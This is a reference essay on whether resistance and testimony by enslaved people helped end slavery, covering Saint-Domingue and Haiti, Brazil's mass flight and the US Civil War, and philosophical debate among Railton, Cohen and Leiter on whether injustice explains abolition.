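# Resistance and testimony of the wronged as a source of moral correction

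## Why a moral error can last when a factual error cannot

Moral correction is a lasting change by which a society stops treating a wrong as acceptable. The usual example is the end of slavery in the Americas, which churches and courts accepted in 1750 and no country there still allowed by the end of 1888. Philosophers and historians disagree about what causes such changes. One view is that the people who suffered the wrong help bring them about by resisting, which makes the practice harder to maintain, and by describing what happened to them, which makes it known. This view responds to a difficulty peculiar to profitable wrongs, which is that the people who hold the error gain by it while others bear the loss.

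A builder who wrongly believes that a thin beam will carry the roof of his own house learns of his mistake when the roof comes down, and he buys a thicker beam. A slaveholder who wrongly believes that he may own the people who cut his cane suffers no such loss. The cane still gets cut and the sugar sells, while the people he owns are forced to work and lose their children and often their lives. He can therefore keep the belief until he dies and pass it on to his heirs.

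How long an error lasts depends mainly on whether the person who makes it suffers the consequences, and only loosely on whether it concerns a fact or a value. Some writers on artificial intelligence do draw the line at values, arguing that reality corrects a machine's beliefs but not its aims. But a builder who sells the house before the first snow can go on trusting thin beams for years. Slaveholders also held many false factual beliefs, which lasted as long as their moral error. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher recalls the endless volumes in which they claimed that enslaved people were happier than the wage workers of the North. She points out that people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for a master. Anyone could have concluded from this that the claim was false, but the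 owners lost nothing by failing to do so.

### Feedback, voice and leverage

The slaveholder mostly lacks the feedback that the builder gets. The systems scientist Donella Meadows (1992) defined feedback in a column as "quick, accurate, emphatic information" about the results of one's own actions. It consists of an effect, a channel that carries the effect, a receiver, and a response. For the builder, the effect is a collapsed roof, and the channel is what he sees and the money he loses. The receiver is the builder himself, who chose the beam, and his response is to use a better one.

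Meadows described a Dutch housing development where some houses happened to have their electricity meters in the basement and others, otherwise identical, had them in the front hall. Households that walked past the meter every day used 30 per cent less electricity. She cited no study, so the figure deserves some caution. Both groups presumably paid their own bills, so seeing their usage sooner seems to have been enough to make households reduce it.

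A feedback channel is a route by which the effects of a practice reach the people able to change it. On a plantation, correction could fail in several ways. An owner living in Paris or London might never see the effects. An overseer saw them daily but had no power over the law. A resident owner saw them and had power, but he might mistake exhaustion for laziness, or understand and prefer the money. Better information helps with the absent owner and perhaps with the one who misunderstands, but not with the one who knows and profits. Meadows ended her column with the same distinction, between people who cannot solve a problem because they do not know about it and people who will not solve it because it does not affect them.

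Meadows wanted people who make decisions to live with the results. In a later column, she borrowed the ecologist Garrett Hardin's phrase "intrinsic responsibility" for arrangements in which people take the full impact of their own actions, as a pilot does by sitting at the front of the plane he flies (Meadows, 1998). She had suggested, by the same logic, that a factory should draw its water downstream from its own outflow pipe and that developers should live in their own developments. She admitted that real examples were distressingly hard to find. Slavery is close to a pure case of the opposite. No legislature was going to make planters work in the cane fields, so someone had to bring the effects of slavery to the people in charge.

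Victims can help correct a moral error through voice and leverage. *Voice* is their ability to say they are being harmed and be heard by people who can act. *Leverage* is their ability to impose consequences on those who harm them or let it happen. The corresponding acts are *testimony*, a first-hand account of a wrong by someone who suffered it, and *resistance*, refusal in action, from slow work and flight to strikes and armed revolt. The abilities and the acts do not always go together. A woman who tells the truth to a court that refuses her evidence has given testimony but has no voice. Workers may strike but have no leverage if their employer can replace them by the afternoon.

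By fleeing, an enslaved person both deprived the owner of a labourer and contradicted his claim that his people were content. Anderson extends the point to smaller acts, such as leaving the plantation without a pass, breaking tools, or killing and roasting one of the owner's pigs. People who did these things were in effect declaring that they did not accept the regime.

### Belief, law and conduct

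Moral correction can occur in belief, law or conduct, and one can change without the others, sometimes within one career. Nesbitt recounts in *Sonthonax's Proclamation* that Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, a French revolutionary official, called for the abolition of slavery in a Paris journal in 1790. Two years later he landed as a government commissioner in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, where the enslaved population had been in revolt for a year. He and his colleague Étienne Polverel swore to uphold slavery and put down the revolt. They failed to defeat the rebels, and in June 1793 they had to fight off an attack by the colony's governor. They first freed the men of the capital who would fight for them, then the wives and children of their soldiers. On 29 August Sonthonax proclaimed general emancipation because he had concluded that nothing less would bring the rebels over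 to the French side. The decree came with work rules that tied the freed people to forced labour.

Sonthonax thought slavery wrong three years before he made the law against it, and conduct on the plantations lagged behind the law. It is harder to say whether he was persuaded or forced to act, because he already held that belief but acted when war left him few other choices. The wording of the decree does not settle the question, since officials tend to describe a forced move as a plan. In the translation printed in *Liberty for All?*, Sonthonax wrote that the commissioners' mission had included preparing a gradual emancipation all along, but Nesbitt says that they had no mandate from Paris to end slavery.

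The distinction between persuasion and force matters to philosophers who ask what counts as moral progress. *What Is Moral Progress?* reserves the term, in its fullest sense, for changes that improve people's moral capacities or result from the exercise of those capacities. By that standard, a planter forced at gunpoint to free his workers has made the world better without making any moral progress himself. *The dynamics of moral progress* disputes the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's separation of progress in beliefs from progress in social practices. It argues that the two are deeply intertwined and that progress is driven mainly by changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under which people judge. That seems right about the long run, since children who grow up under an imposed law may come to find it obvious. But it is still worth asking whether beliefs or practices changed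 first in a particular reform, because a government that has only yielded to pressure may withdraw the concession.

### Who knows where the shoe pinches

A classic argument for democracy explains why the people in charge cannot simply work out the harm for themselves. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey responded to the proposal that experts should govern in place of an ignorant public. He replied that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. He argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Their knowledge of society becomes private, and Dewey did not count private knowledge of social matters as knowledge at all. His argument is mainly about letting people speak, but he also wanted public discussion to force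 administrators to take account of what people needed.

Pain and complaint cannot show by themselves who is in the right. Abolition hurt slaveholders, who complained at length, and Britain and France both paid them compensation. Dewey's remark about the shoe supports only the narrower claim that a society that never hears from the people a practice hurts is judging that practice without the most relevant evidence.

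In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people's rights and interests are safe from disregard only when those people are able, and habitually disposed, to stand up for them. He thought even well-meaning rulers could neglect them. British workers then had no direct share in government, and Mill believed that the classes in Parliament generally wished them well and even erred on the side of generosity, but that hardly any member ever looked at a question from a working man's point of view. On strikes, he wrote, scarcely one leading figure in either House doubted that the masters were wholly in the right. Mill did not claim that the workers were usually nearer the truth, only that they were sometimes quite as near, and that Parliament would have had to argue the matter far less superficially if strikers had been able to make themselves heard there.

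Mill's own case supports his maxim in a way he did not intend. He had worked for thirty-five years in the London office of the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and he held that popular government did not suit every stage of civilisation. In the chapter that defends the maxim, he also calls "Orientals" the most envious people on earth. Anderson uses the term "moral bias" for the way people's own power and advantage distort their moral judgement, and Mill was subject to it despite his intelligence and good intentions.

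### A small model

A piece of arithmetic helps to show how voice and leverage combine. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let G be the wrongdoers' gain from a practice and H the harm to its victims. Let w be the weight that the people who decide give to that harm, where 0 means that they ignore it and 1 means that they count it like their own. C is the cost that resistance can impose, and p is its chance of success. The practice ends when

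pC + wH > G

The builder who lives under his own roof gives the harm its full weight (w = 1), so he stops whenever the harm exceeds the gain, even if nobody resists. In a practice with G = 10 and H = 100, the deciders might give the victims' harm a weight of only 0.02, and resistance might have a one-in-ten chance of imposing a loss of C = 30. Then pC + wH = 3 + 2 = 5, which is less than G, so the practice survives even though its harm is ten times its gain.

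Suppose testimony raises w to 0.08. The sum is then 3 + 8 = 11, and the practice ends. It also ends if nobody's sympathies change but a better-organised revolt has three chances in ten of imposing the same cost, because pC is then 9 and the sum is 9 + 2 = 11. The deciders need not become good people in either case. Even at a weight of 0.08, they count a victim's suffering at less than a tenth of their own.

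If w and pC are both zero, the practice survives however much suffering (H) it causes, because H enters the sum only as wH. The victims then depend on a fall in G or on an outsider taking up their case.

The model treats voice and leverage as independent, but revolt can lower w by frightening the deciders. If the revolt that raises pC to 9 also frightens them into halving the weight they give the victims, from 0.02 to 0.01, the sum is 10, which no longer exceeds G, and slavery survives a revolt that would otherwise have ended it. The model also counts gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, whereas in a colony the planters took the gain and a distant government paid for the troops. It omits the harm that the resisters themselves suffer. The end of a practice also does not show that anyone changed their mind, because revolt can end it while w stays at 0.02. If the threat then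 fades while the gain remains, the same people have the same reasons to start again.

### When slavery ended in law

The National Convention, the revolutionary assembly in Paris, abolished slavery in all French colonies in February 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. By the definition at the head of this section, the 1794 vote changed the law but fell short of moral correction, because the change did not last.

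| Place | Date | Legal act | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue | 1793 | Proclamations by the French commissioners, including that of 29 August | Forced-labour rules for the freed people |
| France | 4 February 1794 | Decree of the National Convention | Took effect in only some colonies; Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 |
| Britain | 1833 to 1838 | Act of Parliament for most of the colonies | Compensation for owners; compulsory "apprenticeship" until 1838 |
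| France | 27 April 1848 | Decree of the provisional government | Freedom for about 251,000 people; compensation for owners |
| United States | 1865 | Thirteenth Amendment, after the Civil War | An exception for punishment of crime |
| Brazil | 1888 | "Golden Law" | No compensation for owners |

Historians dispute even the first row. Nesbitt treats the proclamation of 29 August as freeing every slave in the colony. Stein (1985), in *Abolition of Slavery in the North, West, and South of Saint Domingue*, confines it to the North and distinguishes several proclamations between 21 June and 31 October. He gives most of the credit to Sonthonax and describes the Convention's decree as merely a reaction to his actions. But Sonthonax was seeking the support of an army of rebel slaves, and the Convention voted after three delegates from the colony, one of them a free black man, came to Paris and explained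 the situation.

Those few months provide evidence for each of the three main views of how moral correction happens. The first is that resistance forces it. On this view, slavery ended where enslaved people made it too dangerous or too expensive to keep, and the Haitian Revolution is the best test. The second is that testimony brings it about by teaching the powerful what their position hides from them. The narratives that formerly enslaved writers published test this view most directly. The third is that outsiders bring it about, meaning reformers, officials and voters who were not victims. The best case for this view is British emancipation, which Parliament enacted with no enslaved people among its members or electors.

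## The view that resistance forces moral correction

Frederick Douglass gave the resistance view its best-known statement. He had escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and by the 1850s was the most prominent black abolitionist in the United States. On 3 August 1857 he gave a speech, *West India Emancipation*, in Canandaigua, New York, to mark the anniversary of emancipation in the British West Indies. The crowd was largely black and numbered over a thousand, according to the Frederick Douglass Papers Project. Douglass argued that every gain in human liberty had come from struggle, whether moral, physical or both. "Power concedes nothing without a demand," he said, and he compared people who favoured freedom but disliked agitation to men who want crops without ploughing the ground.

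Douglass thought persuasion mattered too. In his account, William Wilberforce, the leading antislavery speaker in Parliament, sought through eloquence what the slaves sought through outbreaks and violence, and the two together brought emancipation. The rebels added to Wilberforce's proof that slavery was wrong by showing that it was also dangerous, and he used that danger as an argument in Parliament. Douglass therefore gave the slaves a share of the credit and wanted black Americans to follow their example.

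Douglass also cited examples nearer home. In 1851 armed black residents of Christiana, Pennsylvania, fought off a party that had come to seize fugitives and killed the slaveholder who led it. That same year, crowds freed fugitives from custody in Boston and Syracuse. Douglass told his audience that without these acts, slave catchers would have hunted in the hills of New York as freely as they did in Southern swamps. This is a modest claim about leverage, and it is plausible because slave catchers would demand more money if they risked being shot.

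Douglass also claimed that oppressors inflict exactly as much injustice on a people as they will quietly submit to. Taken literally, this is false, and it comes close to blaming enslaved people for their own condition. He said that Virginia had never been nearer to emancipation than in 1831, when Nat Turner led a slave revolt there. The state legislature did debate emancipation that winter, but it voted the proposal down and passed harsher laws against black preaching and assembly. The revolt frightened the legislators into the debate, but they could still expect to put down another revolt.

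### Flight as a general strike

The American Civil War gave enslaved people a far better chance. The Confederate states had seceded to protect slavery, but the federal government at first fought only to restore the Union. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the historian and sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois argued that enslaved people did much to turn this into a war for their freedom. As Northern armies crossed the Potomac and took Fortress Monroe, Port Royal and New Orleans, people left the plantations and went to them. Commanders tried to send them back and even used soldiers to catch them. Du Bois remarked that this was workable only while there was little serious fighting. Once the fighting intensified, the army needed people who could dig, cook, carry, spy and eventually fight.

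Each person who crossed the lines took a worker from a planter and gave one to the Union. Du Bois argued in his chapter *The General Strike* that this transfer of labour won the war. He put the number of black soldiers at 200,000 and the number of other labourers, servants, spies and helpers at perhaps 300,000, in a passage that Corvus Fugit's *1865* (2019) reprints. Another three and a half million people, about seven in every eight, had not left. The South would starve without their labour, and the North could arm them if they came over too.

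Du Bois used "strike" partly as a metaphor, since no union called the workers out and no committee presented terms. He meant that they left the plantations because they objected to the conditions of their work and wanted to halt the plantation economy, not just to stop working. He contrasted them with the rebels of Haiti, who struck "one terrible blow". He thought the workers had no need to do the same because flight offered freedom at less risk.

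The historian James Oakes defends most of this account in *DuBois's "General Strike"*. He notes that the North had other reasons for winning and that the Union army never reached the vast majority of slaves, as Du Bois made clear. Oakes thinks that if Du Bois missed anything, it was the evidence of widespread disruption on farms the army did not enter. He still judges the basic claim sound, because the labour of half a million people was crucial to the Northern victory.

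The Confederacy's conduct supports his argument. More than a third of its population was enslaved and it desperately needed soldiers, yet it did not authorise the enlistment of slaves until March 1865, a few weeks before its main army surrendered. A state that holds so many people against their will can't easily arm them. The North could recruit the same people because it could offer them freedom.

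But the runaways needed an army to run to. The same people had been on the same plantations in 1860, when flight from the Deep South nearly always failed. In the previous section's terms, the war raised both the chance that resistance would succeed (p) and the cost it could impose (C), since losing a field hand hurts a planter more when the enemy gains a soldier. Because p and C are multiplied, we can't assign one fixed share of the result to the army and another to the slaves.

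### Flight in Brazil, 1887 and 1888

Mass flight also helped to end slavery in Brazil, where there was no invading army. During 1887 thousands of enslaved people walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo, then one of the country's richest provinces. Abolitionists around the lawyer Antônio Bento sent agents onto the estates to urge them to leave, and railway workers helped to hide them. Many headed for Jabaquara, a settlement of fugitives near the port of Santos. In October the Military Club, an association of army officers, asked Princess Isabel, the regent, not to use soldiers to hunt runaways.

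Planters who could not bring their workers back began to bargain with those who were left. Many in São Paulo freed their remaining workers on condition that they stay and work for a fixed period. Parliament passed the "Golden Law" in May 1888, less than a week after the government introduced the bill. Brazilian owners, unlike British and French ones, got no compensation, probably in part because many of them no longer had much to sell.

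Slavery also faced other pressures in those years. An 1871 law had freed the children of enslaved women, at least on paper, and the enslaved population had fallen from about 1.5 million in the early 1870s to roughly 700,000 in 1887. São Paulo was paying for Italian immigrants to come and pick coffee, so planters needed slaves less. The abolitionists who helped people flee were mostly free men and women. The fugitives probably determined when slavery ended and how little compensation slaveholders received, but slavery was already weakening when they left.

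Brazilians had also been running away from slavery since the sixteenth century. Palmares, the largest of the fugitive settlements, held thousands of people for most of the seventeenth century until colonial troops destroyed its capital in 1694. The wish to escape was therefore not new in 1887, but the army no longer wanted to chase fugitives.

### Railton on discounted interests

The philosopher Peter Railton offered a general account of when a wronged group's discontent builds up and when it changes anything. He is a moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that hold whatever people believe. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he starts with the example of a roof that collapses under snow. People say that the rafters should have been thicker, and this "should" means only that a roof of that design needs rafters at least two inches by eight to carry such a load. Because snow brings down roofs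 that don't meet this standard, the standard helps explain which roofs are still standing.

Railton proposes that a moral standard can help explain which social arrangements last. His standard, which he calls social rationality, is what people would rationally approve if the interests of everyone affected counted equally and everyone had full and vivid information. An arrangement that heavily discounts some group's interests departs from this standard and, he argues, has a potential for dissatisfaction and unrest, much as a person who neglects some of his own interests is liable to become unhappy.

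This potential may go unrealised. Members of the group may have learned to want only what they already get, and so feel no frustration. They may be too scattered or weak to organise, or too intimidated by repression to act. Unrest becomes more likely when new experiences bring people's wants closer to their interests, when repression weakens, when people gain resources or opportunities to organise, or when they stop believing that change is impossible. Railton illustrates the process with rebellions against feudal estates and with movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. His conditions also fit the two mass flights fairly well.

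| What makes unrest more likely | Confederate states, 1861 to 1865 | Brazil, 1887 and 1888 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker repression | White men left for the army; Union troops occupied plantation districts | Army officers asked not to hunt fugitives |
| New resources or chances to organise | Union camps offered work and later arms | Abolitionists and railway workers helped people to reach a refuge near Santos |
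| An end to the belief that change is impossible | News of escapes passed between plantations | The province of Ceará had ended slavery in 1884 |

Unrest then acts as feedback for the whole society. It pushes decision-makers, and the norms people learn as children, towards giving the group's interests more weight. Those who resist need not have a theory of justice. Railton observes that long-suffering groups often act only when someone takes away a customary right, and that they may want only to get it back. But their unrest can still help produce a new order that gives their interests more weight.

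An unjust arrangement can change people's conduct before anyone believes it is unjust. Railton imagines a society that discounts the interests of some of its members, though all of them think it just. He expects alienation, low morale and declining obedience to appear before anyone changes their mind, and to help explain why people later do. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2007) applies the point to slavery. Injustice can breed unrest even when nobody has recognised it, which is a reply to critics who might say that abolitionists' beliefs explain abolition and the injustice itself explains nothing.

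Railton thinks that over the long run, barring outside disturbances, one might expect an uneven trend towards including the interests of groups that can mobilise to some degree. Under other circumstances one could expect the opposite, and he cites New World plantation slavery, which arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. On his account, norms should come closest to his standard where almost anyone can injure almost anyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises. They should lag where one side can do most of the harm, as with slavery, caste and the subjection of women. This implies that the mechanism is weakest against the wrongs that most need correcting. He calls his historical sketch one-sided and simple-minded, and says he is not competent to judge how well the theory predicts events.

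A further difficulty is that the mechanism responds to the power to cause trouble, which people with bad causes can also have. American slaveholders in 1861 also believed that a government was about to disregard their interests. They mobilised far more effectively than the slaves in any revolt on the continent had, and held out for four years. Railton accepts that such pressure can exclude some interests from consideration while it brings others in. He adds that the people whose interests are excluded then have a new reason for unrest, but they still need the strength to act on it.

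### Cohen's argument about slavery

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen applied this kind of reasoning to slavery in *The arc of the moral universe* (Cohen 1997), which he first drafted for a symposium on moral realism in 1986, the year of Railton's article. The title comes from the saying, which Martin Luther King made famous, that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. Cohen asked whether there is any truth in this, and in particular whether slavery's injustice helped to end it.

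1. Enslaved people had basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. Slavery was unjust because of the ways in which it conflicted with those interests.
3. The same conflicts led slaves to resist, which was costly for their owners, and contributed to moral opposition to slavery.
4. Resistance and opposition made slavery harder to keep going.
5. The injustice of slavery is therefore part of the explanation of its end.

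The third step can happen through leverage or through conviction. In the case of conviction, Cohen says that the injustice of slavery partly explains why people came to believe it was wrong. He insists that he means the effects of the injustice itself, not only the effects of people's believing slavery wrong. If abolitionists had formed their opinion by accident, and would have held it whatever slavery was like, that would be no evidence for his claim.

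The first route does not depend on outsiders' opinions. An owner has to pay for overseers, patrols and locks because the people he owns want to leave, and they want to leave because of what he does to them. He can cut these costs by treating them better, but the costs will not disappear as long as he holds people who want to be free. This explains why enslaved people kept resisting in places that had little else in common.

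Andrés Luco (2019) later defended the idea that moral facts cause moral progress. *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* identifies these facts with natural facts about what would impartially promote well-being in a population facing a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all do so. Luco describes how such facts could produce some progressive changes, in which he includes the abolition of slavery, democratic government and gender equality. He calls the hypothesis credible because it is compatible with research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements.

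The definition fits some of these cases better than others. Slavery was not much of a dilemma for the planters, who benefited from it as a class. The slaves faced a dilemma among themselves, because all of them might have gained from a successful revolt but each had a reason to let others take the first risks. Compatibility with the evidence is also a low standard, because a rival explanation that leaves out moral facts may fit the same evidence.

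### Whether injustice adds anything to the explanation

In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, the philosopher of law Brian Leiter (2001) grants moral realists, for the sake of argument, that the properties in our best explanations of experience are real, but he denies that anyone has shown moral properties to be among them. By his criteria, an explanation is better if it covers more kinds of fact and relies on fewer special assumptions. He thinks injustice adds nothing to an explanation of abolition that already includes slaves' interests and the conflicts over them.

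Leiter can accept the five-step argument's account of resistance and opposition and still reject its conclusion. He allows that people have interests, which he defines in nonmoral terms as what they would desire under suitable conditions. An observer with no moral opinions could then predict that slaves would resist. Leiter also says that Cohen "fudges" by claiming only that injustice partly explains people's convictions. Cohen needs injustice to be part of the best explanation, and Leiter doubts that Cohen has shown this.

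Leiter supports his case with the standard explanation of the end of racial segregation in the American South. Black Southerners moved north as the Southern farm economy collapsed, and by the 1930s and 1940s they had real power in some congressional districts. Black veterans of the Second World War who faced segregation when they tried to use their education and housing benefits led local protests with black trade unionists. Most important, in Leiter's summary, the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for support in Africa and Asia, and segregation was an embarrassment. Historians can give this explanation without mentioning that segregation was unjust.

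Realists can reply that they never meant injustice to be a separate force alongside the other causes. *Moral Explanations* gives "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" as something a historian might say. If being unjust consists in treating people in certain ways, and that treatment made them resist, then injustice was a cause in the same sense that a glass breaks because it is fragile. The explanation from fragility stays true even if the behavior of the glass's molecules fully explains the break. Leiter finds it plausible that a nonmoral explanation does not always undermine a moral one, but he answers that the issue is which explanation is best.

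Realists have a better argument, which appeals to generality. Slavery, serfdom and the denial of the vote work quite differently, and someone who studied each separately might miss that they share a tendency to provoke unrest. Railton uses his idea of social rationality to group them together. Leiter replies that Railton would first have to defend his definition of moral rightness, and then show that using it explains something more. Kantians, for instance, will not accept that definition, Leiter says. One can describe the same cases as "conflict with a group's interests" without taking a position in ethics.

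Explaining resistance by conflicting interests covers too many cases, since abolition conflicted with slaveholders' interests and they resisted it too. The moral description is useful only if arrangements that discount some people's interests prove less stable than those that merely disappoint people who had been getting too much. One could test this historical claim by comparing how often each kind of arrangement breaks down and how much force it takes to maintain. Railton points to historians of revolt who had begun to gather material for such a theory, but neither he nor Leiter makes the comparison. Until someone does, Leiter has the stronger argument about explanation.

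If his account is right, the resistance view remains largely intact as history, since two of his three causes of desegregation involve black Americans gaining power and using it. But defenders of resistance could no longer infer, as they sometimes do, that a struggle's cause was just because the struggle succeeded. If interests and power fully explain a movement's success, that success shows the movement was strong, and a separate argument is needed to show it was right. The slaves had such an argument, and it did not depend on their winning.

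### Why resistance failed for so long

Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and people resisted it throughout. Spartacus's rebels defeated several Roman armies between 73 and 71 BC, but Rome eventually beat them and crucified some 6,000 prisoners, and Roman slavery continued. In 869 enslaved labourers and their allies in southern Iraq began the Zanj revolt, which the Abbasid caliphate took fourteen years to suppress. Slavery continued in the region for another thousand years. Resistance therefore cannot be sufficient to end slavery. Because it was present throughout slavery's history, it also cannot explain on its own why slavery ended in the nineteenth century.

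A defender might answer by adapting Railton's example of the roof. A roof may bear snow every winter for a century and collapse only once its rafters have rotted. The snow still helps explain the collapse, because an equally rotten roof in a warm country might have stood for another decade. Resistance could likewise have put steady pressure on slavery, while war, a divided elite or cheaper labour determined when it ended. On this account the slaves helped bring about abolition, but other factors mostly explain its date. Some historians, including João Pedro Marques, think even this gives the slaves too large a role.

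Resistance did not put steady pressure on rulers, because they learned from it. In *The Perpetual Struggle*, Buchanan describes hierarchy and resistance as evolving together since the earliest human societies. When people resist, those at the top adopt new strategies, which in turn prompt new forms of resistance. Both sides use moral ideas, so a revolt may leave the rulers with better patrols and a more persuasive justification for their rule. Nothing in this process guarantees that the resisters will ever get ahead. Hanno Sauer is more hopeful. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement, but he also thinks these mechanisms need the right institutions.

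Failed resistance could still change conduct. Railton notes that discontented groups have won concessions even in societies that remained very hierarchical. Slaves in parts of the Americas secured garden plots, market days or limits on night work by making trouble when an overseer took them away. Although these concessions didn't alter the law, and may have helped slavery to last by making it a little easier to endure, they could mean food for the slaves' children.

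Michael Blake, a philosopher who admires Cohen's work, doubts that injustice is much of a guide to how long an institution will survive. In a review of Cohen's later book, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Blake (2012) argues that people have many ways of persuading themselves that the arrangement they live under is just. He believes economic inequality in the United States is unjust, yet many Americans with low incomes vote against policies that would reduce it. Railton's conditions allow for this, since people may not want what is in their interests. But if stability and unrest are both compatible with injustice, then learning that an institution is unjust does little to help us predict its future.

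Blake also asks what it takes for an institution to disappear. Slavery ended in American law in 1865, but many of the features that had made it repugnant came back after federal troops withdrew from the South in 1877 and the segregation regime known as Jim Crow took hold. Du Bois called a later chapter of his book "Back Toward Slavery". The planters still wanted cheap and obedient labour, and the freed people had lost the army that had made their flight effective.

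## What the Haitian Revolution changed and what it hardened

Unlike the freed people of the American South, who depended on an army that could leave, those of Saint-Domingue became the army themselves and were still armed when the French government decided to restore slavery. The colony had about half a million enslaved people in 1791 and exported more sugar than any other in the world, so both sides had much to lose.

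### How France came to abolish slavery

On the night of 22 August 1791, enslaved workers on the colony's northern plain rose in revolt, and within weeks they had burned hundreds of plantations. According to the political theorist Adom Getachew's *Universalism After the Post-colonial Turn* (2016), they first demanded three days a week to work their own gardens and an end to the whip, not freedom for everyone. In December two of their leaders, Jean-François and Georges Biassou, offered to send most of their followers back to work in exchange for an amnesty and freedom for a few hundred people at most. The colonial assembly rejected the offer and chose to go on fighting, even though the terms would have let it keep slavery.

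In April 1792, legislators in Paris responded to the revolt by giving full political rights to the colony's free men of colour, many of whom owned slaves, in the hope that they would help to put it down. Years of campaigning by French abolitionists had won some support for this measure, but it took the revolt to win a majority. The slaves got nothing. One deputy, Blangilly, asked his colleagues to consider that the rebels might simply want to be free, but he then proposed a law to make slavery milder.

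In early 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain. Spain held the eastern part of the island and recruited the rebel bands, offering freedom to those who fought. The commissioners' emancipation decrees that summer were therefore attempts to win over soldiers whom Spain had already offered freedom. On 29 August, the day of Sonthonax's proclamation of general emancipation, Toussaint Louverture, a rebel officer in Spanish service, issued his own call for liberty and equality for all. Britain landed troops in September at the invitation of planters who wanted to keep their slaves. Louverture brought his troops over to the French the following May, before official word that Paris had abolished slavery reached the colony.

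Three deputies from Saint-Domingue reached Paris in January 1794. Jean-Baptiste Belley was a former slave who had bought his freedom, Jean-Baptiste Mills was of mixed descent, and Louis Dufaÿ was white. The planters' agents had them arrested, but the Convention released them and gave them their seats on 3 February. The next day Dufaÿ told the Convention that black soldiers had saved the colony and that the commissioners could not have held it without freeing them. The Convention abolished slavery by acclamation. Georges Danton welcomed the vote as a triumph of liberty and a blow that would finish the English.

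For Saint-Domingue, then, the Convention ratified an emancipation that had already happened. But its decree covered every French colony, including several where nobody had freed the slaves, and ratification cannot explain that. Some deputies probably meant what they had said about the rights of man since 1789. Others saw that a promise of freedom might lead slaves in the British islands to revolt. Both motives favored the same vote in 1794, so we cannot separate them by looking at the vote, though the later history of the colonies helps.

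| Colony | After the decree of 1794 | After 1802 | Final end of slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue | Freed people were already serving in the army | French army failed to regain control | 1793 |
| Guadeloupe | A French commissioner freed the slaves and recruited them to drive out the British | French troops defeated the black soldiers and restored slavery | 1848 |
| Martinique | Britain occupied the island, and slavery continued | France took the island back with slavery intact | 1848 |
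| Réunion | Colonists refused to apply the decree | Slavery continued | 1848 |

The decree took effect where France needed black soldiers and had officials on the spot to recruit them, but it freed no one on Réunion, where the colonists were strong enough to ignore Paris.

### Restoration and independence

After Britain and France agreed preliminary terms of peace in October 1801, Napoleon Bonaparte no longer needed black troops to fight the British, and the British navy no longer blocked his ships. That winter he sent an army to Saint-Domingue under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc. In May 1802 the legislature voted by 211 to 63 to maintain slavery in the colonies that Britain was returning. The 63 votes against suggest that some legislators had come to believe in abolition, though others may only have wanted to oppose Napoleon. Merchants had never accepted abolition. According to *المرسوم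 الأسود* (2026), an Arabic-language Al Jazeera article on French slavery, the slaving port of Nantes resisted it in 1794 and rejoiced when Napoleon reversed it.

Louverture had governed the colony since the late 1790s without breaking with France. Leclerc's men seized him in June 1802 and shipped him to a French prison, where he died. Several of his generals, including Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had by then gone over to the French. They changed their minds after news arrived that summer that French troops were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, and in October they deserted with their soldiers. Yellow fever was killing the French, and a new war with Britain from May 1803 cut off their supplies. The philosopher Peter Hallward, in *Haitian inspiration*, puts Napoleon's losses at 50,000 troops, as many as the British prime minister William Pitt had lost before him. The last French forces left Saint-Domingue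 at the end of 1803, and on 1 January 1804 Dessalines declared Haiti independent.

The comparison with Guadeloupe is the best evidence that leverage decided the outcome. The same government ruled both colonies under the same abolition decree and turned against it in the same year. The people of Guadeloupe wanted freedom as much as the Haitians did, and French opinion was no more hostile to them. Black soldiers there resisted too, and several hundred of them blew themselves up with their commander, Louis Delgrès, to avoid capture. But Guadeloupe was a smaller island with a smaller army, and the French won before disease could destroy their forces. They restored slavery, which lasted forty-six years.

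Haitians won only part of what they had fought for. Louverture and Dessalines both kept field workers on the plantations by force, because they needed exports to pay for an army. In early 1804 Dessalines also had most of the remaining French colonists killed, several thousand people. Defenders of slavery cited the massacre for decades, usually without mentioning the war of extermination that French commanders had waged the year before.

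### News that Paris could not believe

In *An Unthinkable History*, a chapter of *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argues that the revolution was "unthinkable even as it happened". He opens with a colonist named La Barre, who wrote to his wife in 1790 that a revolt was impossible and that he slept with his doors and windows open. Planters saw resistance and passed harsh laws against it, but they explained each case separately. They would say that one man had run away because his master was unusually cruel, another because he was hungry, and that a woman had killed herself in a fit of temper. Trouillot thinks planters held on to these explanations because mass resistance would have meant that something was wrong with the system.

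When the first reports of the revolt reached France, many people assumed that they were false. Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the abolitionist Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the assembly so on 30 October 1791, when the rebels had been burning plantations for two months. He argued that fifty thousand slaves could not have gathered so fast and acted together. He said that slaves could not have thought of rebelling by themselves, and that no white or mixed-race person would have been mad enough to incite them. Even if they had rebelled, he added, 1,800 French soldiers would have beaten them.

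After news of the revolt was confirmed, people changed their explanations more than the assumptions behind them. Conservatives blamed republicans and republicans blamed royalists, while others suspected the British or the free people of colour. France tried several officials, including Sonthonax, for fomenting the revolt. As late as 1802, commentators expected Leclerc to win easily.

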